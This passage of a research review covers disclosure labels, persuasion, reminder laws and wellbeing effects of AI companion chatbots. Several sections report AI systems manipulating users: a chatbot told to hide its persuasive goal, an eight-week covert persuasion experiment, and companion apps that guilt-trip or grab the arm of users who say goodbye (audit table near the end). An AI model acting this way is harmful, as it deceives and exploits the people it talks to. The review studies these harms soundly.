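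It is less clear which part of the intent disclosure worked, because people learned the chatbot's goal, its method and its orders to hide the goal all at once. Orders to hide the goal make any campaign look bad, so an operator who gave no such orders might lose less influence by disclosing its instructions. The researchers also chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, and they required everyone to stay for at least two rounds. In real life, some people would close the window as soon as they read the card. The effect may also weaken as people get used to such notices.

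Even people who had just read the chatbot's instructions moved 6.3 points towards its position. Some of its arguments may have been good, and a person can sensibly accept a good argument from someone who is trying to persuade them, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean the disclosure failed.

### Does it matter what people believe?

The simplest explanation for the different results is that a label matters only when it changes what people believe. Kleinert's students could learn what their partner was only from the researchers, so the label determined whether they thought they were confiding in a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew they were talking to an AI with or without a label. If this is right, a label should have the most effect on someone who would not otherwise know they were writing to an AI, and the least on someone who has downloaded a companion chatbot.

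But a label can change who people think wrote a message without making the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled it as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With a label, around nine in ten believed it.

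The messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average, whatever the label. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. The AI label may have had a small effect on people who believed it, since the gap between the two labels grew to 1.8 points when the researchers excluded those who didn't (p = 0.063). That gap is still under a fifth of the messages' average effect. The label also seemed to matter more to older readers.

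A better explanation is that a label matters when it changes a belief that the response depends on. An argument for paying student athletes is equally strong whoever writes it, but feeling close to the writer depends on believing that someone is there. Gallegos and colleagues used messages that relied on evidence and expert opinion, and they expect an AI label to do more damage to a personal, human-sounding appeal. This seems likely. For example, a message that begins "When my husband died" gives the reader no reason to believe anything if the writer never had a husband. Much of what people write to each other in text relationships is similarly personal.

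*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in live conversations. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Some thought they were talking to an AI, while others heard only that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and expert labels.

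In comments at the end, 21% of the "expert" group suspected an AI, which weakens the test. Another 45% clearly described a human, and the rest didn't write enough to tell. However, excluding those who suspected an AI made no significant difference to the result.

A newer experiment had a conflicting result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model debate COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who distrusted the vaccine. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who thought they were debating an AI and about 13 among those who thought they were debating a student, journalist or trainee social worker (d = 0.30). The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less defensive with a machine, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat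 to their freedom to decide.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group, about a third of it, because they doubted that their partner was human. These people may have been the hardest to persuade. If they had shifted by 7 points, as the AI-label group did, the average for the whole human-label group would have been about 11 points. If they hadn't shifted at all, it would have been just under 9. The exclusions could account for much of the gap between the two groups, though probably not all of it.

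The researchers offer two other reasons for the conflict with Boissin's results. People may care more who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and they may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. The messages could also have contributed, because the researchers had instructed the model to write like a human under both labels, and people who expected an AI may have found them oddly blunt. For now, an AI label usually doesn't seem to change how well factual messages persuade people, but it may make them less persuasive on subjects where people feel personally at risk.

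### Feeling heard

People who want comfort care more about who is replying than people who want arguments do. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and then read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but people rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a human had written them.

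*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that the effect in the first of these studies was 0.34 standard deviations for empathy and 0.43 for a measure of shared warmth and trust. Zhao, a Stanford doctoral student, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 participants and found a slightly larger effect on empathy (0.47). Both groups, including the people who thought an AI had written to them, still rated the replies above 8 out of 10.

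The label most clearly affected whether people thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. In Zhao's replication, its effect on whether people felt understood was smaller and not significant. This fits the idea that the label changes people's responses only if it changes a relevant belief. Most people accept that an AI can work out why a bereaved person is sad, but many doubt that it can share that sadness.

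These experiments hold the words constant, so they may overstate the harm the label does in practice. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard if they thought a message came from an AI. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) that these two effects roughly cancelled out when each message was labelled accurately, so people felt equally heard by AI and human writers. An AI that discloses its identity could therefore comfort people about as well as a human stranger, at least in a single reply.

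According to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, people nevertheless tend to choose human empathy over an AI's, even when they have to wait for it and even though they sometimes rate the AI's words more highly. A label could therefore matter a good deal by letting people choose a human instead. Experiments that assign everyone a partner miss this effect.

Knowing that a partner is an AI can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 employed US adults, on support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. In some studies, people who believed the support came from an AI worried less about what the supporter thought of them, and their wellbeing improved more as a result. In others, people found the AI more empathic than they had expected, which made its support seem more effective.

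This doesn't necessarily contradict Rubin's results. Someone who wants another person to care about them loses something when they learn the reply came from an AI, but someone who is embarrassed may be relieved. Raveendhran and Foulk measured people's feelings right after a brief exchange about a small slight, so the relief may not extend to serious trouble. Still, their result means a company can't assume a label will always make its product less comforting.

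People seem to rate a message about as low when they think an AI helped write it as when they think an AI wrote all of it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less empathic when they thought an AI had written it (d = 0.27), and by almost the same amount when they thought a human had written it with an AI's help (d = 0.26). Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect without any label, since people who suspected that a human had used AI rated the reply lower. A dating-app user or therapist who admits to using ChatGPT may therefore get little credit for the parts they wrote themselves, which gives them a reason not to admit it.

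One small experiment doesn't fit the belief explanation. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 people chatted with "Sam", introduced as a human research assistant, and with "Chatbot D12". Both were the same chatbot following the same script. People wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, even though most suspected that both were chatbots. They may have half-believed the introduction or played along with it, as Weizenbaum's users did when he asked them to imagine a psychiatrist. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that a human name could undo part of a label's effect.

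### Effort, trust and doing what the AI asks

People seem to put a little less effort into writing to an AI. Kleinert's students wrote 182 words on average when they thought their partner was an AI and 198 when they thought it was human, a drop of about 8% (p = 0.022). The share of personal words was the same, so they confided at the same rate. Boissin's participants used a slightly narrower vocabulary with the AI than with the supposed expert. In Kleinert's experiment, students who wrote more also felt closer to their partner, but this correlation can't show which caused the other.

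Disclosing the chatbot's intent had the opposite effect on effort. People who knew that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was trying to change their minds sent slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 compared with 3.0), perhaps because they had more to argue about. A long conversation is therefore not a reliable sign that someone trusts the chatbot.

There is little evidence on trust itself. In the medical study, people rated advice from an AI as less reliable (d = 0.28) but equally easy to understand. The 22 people who chatted with Sam and D12 trusted them about equally, though such a small experiment could easily miss a difference. Kleinert and colleagues also had students play a game in which they could send a partner real money in the hope of getting some back. Almost half sent the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped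 the game from their analysis.

That game came closest to testing whether people do what their correspondent asks, which is what matters most in a scam. People give up nothing by moving a slider towards a policy or choosing a picture of overlapping circles. Gressel's seven-day experiment did include a request, but the volunteers thought both partners were human, so it can't show whether a label would have made them less likely to agree. The results on closeness suggest that a label might have, since people do favours for friends. The results on persuasion suggest it would have made little difference if the request came with a good enough reason.

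## Does disclosure still do anything after weeks or months?

No published trial seems to have directly tested whether disclosure still has an effect after weeks or months. Such a trial would randomly assign people to get labels or reminders, or none, and then follow everyone for weeks. The experiments on labels lasted minutes, and the longer studies of chatbot use didn't vary what people were told about their correspondent. The evidence on long use is therefore indirect, and comes from studies of how people's view of a chatbot changes, research on other kinds of repeated warning, and an eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion. Lawmakers in New York and elsewhere have already required reminders.

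### The case against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may fail or even do harm. The paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, drew on other people's research. The argument also appears in a UW-Milwaukee press release, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, and in an interview with Campos-Castillo by Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*.

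Several studies have found that people with strong attachments to chatbots know perfectly well that the chatbots aren't human. This casts doubt on the assumption behind reminder laws, that people will depend less on a companion if they keep in mind that it isn't human. Other research also casts doubt on it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people talked to ChatGPT or a similar chatbot about personal matters and grew more attached to it.

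These studies show that people can become attached to an AI even when they know it is one, but they don't show that reminders fail to reduce attachment. A reminder can affect people who already know the fact, as when some drivers slow down at a speed limit sign on their own street. Campos-Castillo told Higley only that there is "no clear evidence" that reminders stop people from forming attachments.

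Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and they don't expect it to judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to increase attachment, so a reminder meant to weaken attachment by telling these people that the chatbot isn't human could instead strengthen it.

The least convincing part of the argument is the claim that a reminder makes people confide more. The link between confiding and liking is well established, but there is little evidence for this claim. In Kleinert's 15-minute experiment, students who thought their partner was an AI confided at the same rate as the others and felt slightly less close. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the first step of the argument. If a reminder tells users nothing new, it can only affect them by bringing a known fact to mind, and that could just as easily make them hold back.

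Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people get comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't human. A notice could make a lonely person feel lonelier by reminding them that their one source of support is a machine. They warn that in the most extreme cases, a notice could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo says a young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message.

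Such a wish is a good reason for caution, but nothing in the two accounts suggests that a reminder prompted the message. There is stronger evidence for the sadness, although people can feel it without a reminder, and nobody has measured how much a reminder adds to it.

The wording of the notice probably matters too. Campos-Castillo describes New York's reminder as including a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted law doesn't require that statement. A notice without it seems less likely to hurt someone who loves their companion, though it also gives them less information.

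Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and they expect the most harm when someone has turned to a chatbot because they feel lonely or isolated. Frei and Sparzynski, by contrast, suggested limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) also called for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, and China's rules direct them at users who show signs of excessive dependence. Both sides are describing the same people, but they disagree about whether those people have the most to gain or the most to lose from a reminder.

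### Users who may not know

The best reply to Laestadius and Campos-Castillo is that some users don't know, or don't remember, that they are writing to an AI. Young children may not understand what an AI is. People with dementia or a brain injury may understand a notice and forget it within hours. Thongbue Wongbandue, a stroke survivor, set out to meet Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie". A reminder would at least have appeared again after the label had scrolled out of sight.

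A user's understanding of what a chatbot is can also weaken during use. Dohnány and colleagues, in *Nature Mental Health*, propose that long conversations can create a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable person's biases reinforce each other. They suggest that this hardens false beliefs, makes the relationship seem deeper and isolates the person further. If they are right, someone who knew exactly what they were downloading could be much less sure three months later, and a single notice on the first day would come too early to address the change.

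This reply also rests mostly on reasoning. Dohnány and colleagues propose a mechanism, but a reminder wouldn't necessarily interrupt it. A banner every three hours may do little against a chatbot that agrees with a delusion in every message. The Undark piece presents reminders as one measure among several, and also calls for chatbots to stop mirroring delusions and to direct people in crisis to human support. There seems to be no trial of reminders with children or people with cognitive impairments either.

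The two positions are compatible because they concern different users. A reminder can correct the false belief of someone who is confused about whether they are talking to an AI, which is what disclosure does best. For an adult who already knows, the benefit is unproven and there is some risk of distress. In practice, an operator often can't tell which kind of user it has, and a confused person is unlikely to say so.

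### Does a companion seem more human over time?

The case for repeating the disclosure would be stronger if people gradually came to see a chatbot as more human. Results on whether this happens are mixed and depend heavily on who the users are.

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Of these, 155 finished, including 78 in the chatbot group. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated how much the chatbot could feel emotions such as love or fear, whether it was conscious, whether it could plan and remember, and how human it seemed.

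The researchers don't report whether the average rating rose or fell, but they found that people who wanted someone to talk to more on the first day, before they heard about their task, tended to anthropomorphise the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness had almost no correlation with anthropomorphism (0.03). The link between wanting company and anthropomorphism was about as strong on day 7 (0.34) as on day 21 (0.38), so it didn't take three weeks to appear.

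Some of this may reflect how people answer questionnaires, since participants who played word games also attributed mental qualities to the games. Few people in the chatbot group became regular users. Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of 65 people said they had kept using Replika, while 40 of 65 said they had kept playing the games.

A larger study also found that how human an AI seemed depended a great deal on the person rating it. In Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with an AI assistant about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After each one, they rated how much it had felt like talking to a human. These ratings changed more than people's convictions did, but mostly by small amounts. The factors the researchers measured explained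 about 21% of the variation in the ratings, and allowing for other stable differences between people raised this to 64%. These were structured discussions with an assistant, so the findings may not apply well to companionship.

Relationships with AI companions seem to develop differently when people choose the companion than when a researcher assigns it. Guingrich and Graziano describe two earlier studies that illustrate this. Skjuve and colleagues spent 12 weeks following 28 people who had recently started using Replika, and found that their relationships with it formed gradually, much as human relationships do. Croes and Antheunis asked 118 people to have seven five-minute chats with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over three weeks. They liked it less and confided in it less as time went on, and at the end they didn't see it as a friend.

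Mitsuku was a much weaker conversationalist than current chatbots, which could explain part of the difference. But the comparison also suggests that if researchers test reminders by recruiting ordinary volunteers and assigning them a companion, most may never become attached enough for a reminder to matter.

### Do people in AI romances think the partner is real?

The most detailed recent evidence on very attached users comes from *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 30 people in romantic or otherwise intimate relationships with an AI, recruited mainly through a Chinese social media platform, and asked, among other things, how they would describe the relationship. The medians below are calculated from the details the paper gives for each person.

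| How people described the relationship | Number of people | Median experience with AI partners |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | 12 | 4 months |
| Both virtual and real | 6 | 8 months |
| Virtual at first, then real | 8 | 16.5 months |
| Real | 4 | 10.5 months |

Eleven of the 17 people with less than ten months' experience called the relationship simply virtual, but only one of the 13 with ten months or more did. She compared her AI to a male host hired at a bar.

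This gap is unlikely to be chance, but it has two possible explanations. The relationship may come to seem real with time, as eight of the interviewees said it had. Alternatively, people who never see it as more than virtual may get bored and leave, so fewer of them remain to interview after a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and 108 of the 439 who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots.

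The answers also concern the relationship rather than the partner, and a person can call a relationship real while knowing that the other party is software. One woman told Pang and colleagues that her partner was "just a server sitting somewhere", but that the butterflies she felt when he messaged were entirely real. A man insisted that an AI was still only code. Others saw the partner as real too, in some sense. One man, whose AI had promised to wait for him even if he married someone else, asked, "How can she be unreal?" One woman held that her partner exists in a world the two of them had built out of language.

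In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *'My Dataset of Love'* (Wang, Pang and Hui, 2025), a woman said she believed her AI partner had a soul, which she could still feel when the underlying model changed. She plainly knew there was a model, so a notice that she wasn't talking to a human would not have contradicted her beliefs. A notice that the AI has no feelings might have contradicted them, but she had presumably heard that view before.

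Many interviewees described working to keep the relationship believable. Pang and colleagues call this a "magic circle", a term from game studies for a space in which players agree to take the game seriously. One woman opened the app only late at night, alone, with the lights off. Another made up a car crash that had given her partner amnesia so she wouldn't have to admit the chatbot's memory had reset. A third compared a content filter blocking a romantic exchange to a chaperone kicking down the bedroom door.

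A reminder would probably feel much the same to these users. They would probably resent it, work it into the story or wait for it to pass, and would probably learn little from it. This fits the first part of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument. Some interviewees grieved when an update changed their partner, which makes the warning about distress more plausible.

However, an interruption isn't always harmful. Several interviewees had noticed, without being prompted, that they were socialising less and made an effort to see more people. A well-timed pause might lead others to do the same, although telling them how long they had been chatting might work better than reminding them that they were chatting with an AI.

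The sample limits how far these findings apply. Nearly all the interviewees were young women from one online community, where members share advice on AI partners. The researchers belong to that community and acknowledge that this could incline them towards favourable interpretations. Their membership may also have made interviewees more candid, and several said they were relieved not to have to defend their attachment.

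### What happens to a notice people see every day?

Even a user who would benefit from a reminder may soon stop noticing it. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that recurs without consequences. The best evidence comes from computer security, where companies have shown people the same warnings for decades.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they saw repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. It fell much less when the warning's appearance kept changing. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw a warning about the permissions each app requested. Those who saw the standard warning heeded it less and less, while those whose warnings changed in appearance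 kept heeding them at a much higher rate.

People don't ignore every familiar warning, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored at most about a quarter of the warnings about malicious websites, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. One likely reason is that connection warnings often appear on harmless sites, so people learn that nothing bad happens when they click past them.

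For someone who knows their companion is an AI, a reminder is like a security warning on a harmless site, because it never contains anything they need to act on. People may tune out reminders even faster than security warnings, which at least require a decision, because a reminder can scroll past while they are typing.

The effect on a daily notice could be large. Suppose a New York user reads the first notice and is 5% less likely to read each later notice than the one before it. Over 90 days, they would read about 20 notices on average, with about 16 in the first month and fewer than one in the third. The 5% is only for illustration, and overnight recovery would slow the decline. But the general pattern is awkward for lawmakers, because users would read the notice less often as the relationship deepened.

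Habituation also weakens the case against reminders. A banner that nobody reads can't make anyone feel lonelier, so a fixed notice may well do little good or harm. A company could get people to notice it again by varying the wording and design, but then it could presumably upset them as well as inform them. Anyone designing a more noticeable reminder therefore has more reason to find out first whether it distresses people.

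Spacing notices out should also help, since attention recovers during a break. Utah requires mental health chatbots to repeat the notice when a user returns after more than seven days away, which fits this evidence better than a fixed daily banner. Disclosure on request also avoids most of the problem of people tuning out notices, because it appears only when someone asks.

### Eight weeks with a hidden aim

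A reminder that a chatbot is an AI doesn't reveal what its operator wants. A chatbot with a hidden aim would have many chances to pursue it over months, but in the longest experiment on this, small nudges barely added up.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people, randomly assigned to three groups, used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

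| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is small enough that it could be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of averages would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Even at the top of that range, the covert effect would be about 0.12, or a third of the open one. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the range.

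The open conversation came at the end, so its effect may have had little time to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would be left after a month, still far more than eight weeks of covert argument produced.

Exposure is a more likely explanation for the difference than openness. An openly persuasive conversation is about the policy from beginning to end, whereas someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may hardly ever mention economic policy. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and their belief still fell by about 9 points out of 100. Rauchfleisch and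 Jungherr's disclosure of intent did roughly halve persuasion, but it also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its goal.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can do little to advance a hidden political aim if it has to wait for the user to raise the subject. Even a perfect disclosure of that aim could then prevent only about a one-point shift. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have them.

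The result is much less reassuring about companions and hidden AIs. An operator that wants a lonely user to keep paying doesn't have to wait for a rare topic, since the relationship itself comes up every day. Changing someone's opinion on a policy they have already thought about is also different from getting them to stay up another hour or cancel a dinner with friends. The experiment measured a political attitude, so it can't show whether a chatbot could gradually change such habits.

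The third group had used the chatbot for eight weeks before it tried to persuade them. Their experience was broadly closer than the first group's to a romance scam, in which weeks of grooming lead to an open request. The experiment couldn't show whether those eight weeks made people easier to persuade, because it had no comparison group that had the same conversation with a chatbot they had never used.

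## What harms remain when people know and no longer care?

Nearly everyone who uses a companion chatbot knows it is an AI, so labeling it as one can't prevent whatever harm the relationship does them. Users' feelings about this vary widely, and some are content. Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI, thought the relationship had been good for them. One woman in mental health treatment said her companion made her more stable and helped her keep taking her medication.

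Others know they are talking to an AI and are sad, often because they have nobody else. A user quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) called Character.AI "the only social interaction I get on a daily basis".

Still others say correctly that they are writing to an AI but treat it as a person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) told volunteers they would chat with an AI companion, which objected when they tried to leave. Of 250 people who wrote back, 43% answered politely, and one assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Politeness doesn't prove that anyone thought the chatbot had feelings, since many people also thank ChatGPT. But people can evidently know what a chatbot is and still feel some obligation to it.

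### Do conversations with an AI make people lonelier?

The most worrying result comes from France, where Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their sample to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). The other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. Yet they found the conversations pleasant, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which puts the sample at 12,365 people.

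Because people were assigned to groups at random, the instruction to talk to an AI very probably caused these changes, but they may be small. The trial's registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), was to recruit enough people to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which is probably less than most people would notice in themselves. It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI, because the control group had no daily task, and a month of dwelling on personal matters might make people feel worse even in a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

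In a smaller Canadian trial that did include a diary, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam, or writing one sentence a day about their lives (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% in both the chatbot and diary groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

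Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and eased students' bad moods more than the diary did. But students were less likely to show care in return, and Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks giving support may be what was missing. There is also a simpler explanation. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that the student pairs had met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions. A student who texts someone on the same campus may also gain a friend to have lunch with. The researchers caution that their results don't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

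*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

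The differences between Fang's groups are better evidence, but they were tiny. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who chose their own topics, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Text users were a little lonelier than voice users, though the advantage of voice disappeared among people who chatted for longer.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in Britain talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Some got a warm AI that tried to build a relationship, and others got a cool, formal one. Which AI they got made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

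The most favourable experiments measured loneliness soon after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube. The relief recurred through a week of daily use but didn't build up.

| Trial | Length | What researchers compared AI use with | Result |
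|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Single sessions, and one week | Talking to a person, YouTube, a journal or doing nothing | Short-term relief, similar to talking to a person |
| UBC Psychology | 2 weeks | Texting a student, or a diary | No better than the diary |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Slightly less loneliness, cause unclear |
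| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Cooler versions of the same AI | No detectable difference in social or emotional health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Carrying on as usual | More loneliness and depression |

Differences in when the effects were measured explain much of the conflict. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot. They can feel relief for an hour and still be no better, or slightly worse, after a month.

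The French result is harder to reconcile with the others, but small trials could easily have missed a small harm. Kirk's trial was larger, and its participants can be compared with a separate group who had only one conversation. People's emotional health was almost exactly the same after a month of emotional conversations as after a single conversation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 standard deviations worse to 0.07 better. This comparison is imperfect because the two groups weren't randomised against each other. If the effect in the French trial was close to the smallest that trial could detect, the two results barely disagree.

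### Heavy use

The evidence that heavy use is harmful is mostly correlational. In Fang's trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended on it more and had more trouble controlling their use. But the researchers didn't assign the time people spent, which ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day, and people may well chat for longer when they're having a bad month.

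A study of Character.AI users by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon has the same limitation. According to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, users who chatted more often, confided more and had fewer human relationships reported lower wellbeing.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people became more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and those who did tended to become lonelier. A researcher told 404 Media that this suggests a feedback loop, but he cautioned against calling it a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

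Hours of use may also be a poor measure of harm. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after an earlier experiment about AI use that was hard to control and interfered with the rest of life. People with stronger motives of any kind for using AI were more likely to report such problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did. However, the follow-up survey asked about emotional use and problematic use at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

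### Emotional dependence

Kirk's trial gives the best evidence on how attachment grows, because the researchers controlled how strongly the AI encouraged a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted it to create five versions. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user's life.

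At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cooler ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four. Yet people were six points sadder when their conversations with the warmer versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood. Psychologists distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes but no longer enjoy them much.

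Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency formation. That figure isn't informative by itself. About 68% of participants wanted the AI more over time and about 41% liked it less, so about 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated.

The comparison between versions is more useful. For every 23 people who got a warmer AI instead of a cooler one, about one more came to want the AI more while enjoying it less. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, as companion users usually do, it was one more in every 11. This is a real effect of design, but it is much less serious than distress or being unable to manage daily life. The friendliest version produced less attachment than a moderately friendly one, perhaps because people found it too much.

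At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Some of this must be politeness, but people who had talked to it for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to it once.

Severe dependence is easier to find among people who chose their AI companions. When Ma, He and colleagues (2026) recruited interviewees for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, some candidates asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several then declined. Many people would ask a human partner too, but a company controls what an AI partner advises.

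### When the user tries to leave

Companion apps often make it harder to say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to make the user stay, such as guilt-tripping the user, hinting at something interesting to come, or having the character grab the user's arm.

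| App | Farewells that met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The often-quoted average of 37% falls to 31% when it includes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Flourish also shows that a companion app can let people leave.

The audit can't show whether the companies intended this behaviour. A character could grab someone's arm because a designer wanted longer sessions, or because the model was imitating romantic fiction. The companies do have a motive, because their apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising.

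These replies keep people chatting, at least briefly. In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those told that the AI had "one more thing" to say stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. People stayed out of curiosity or to argue, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it. Three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

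An extra minute and a half is a small harm. It could add up for someone who says goodbye every night, but only 12% to 23% of conversations included a farewell in three sets of chats with other bots. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users probably encounter these tactics most often. Manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive, which gives companies some reason to avoid the crudest versions.

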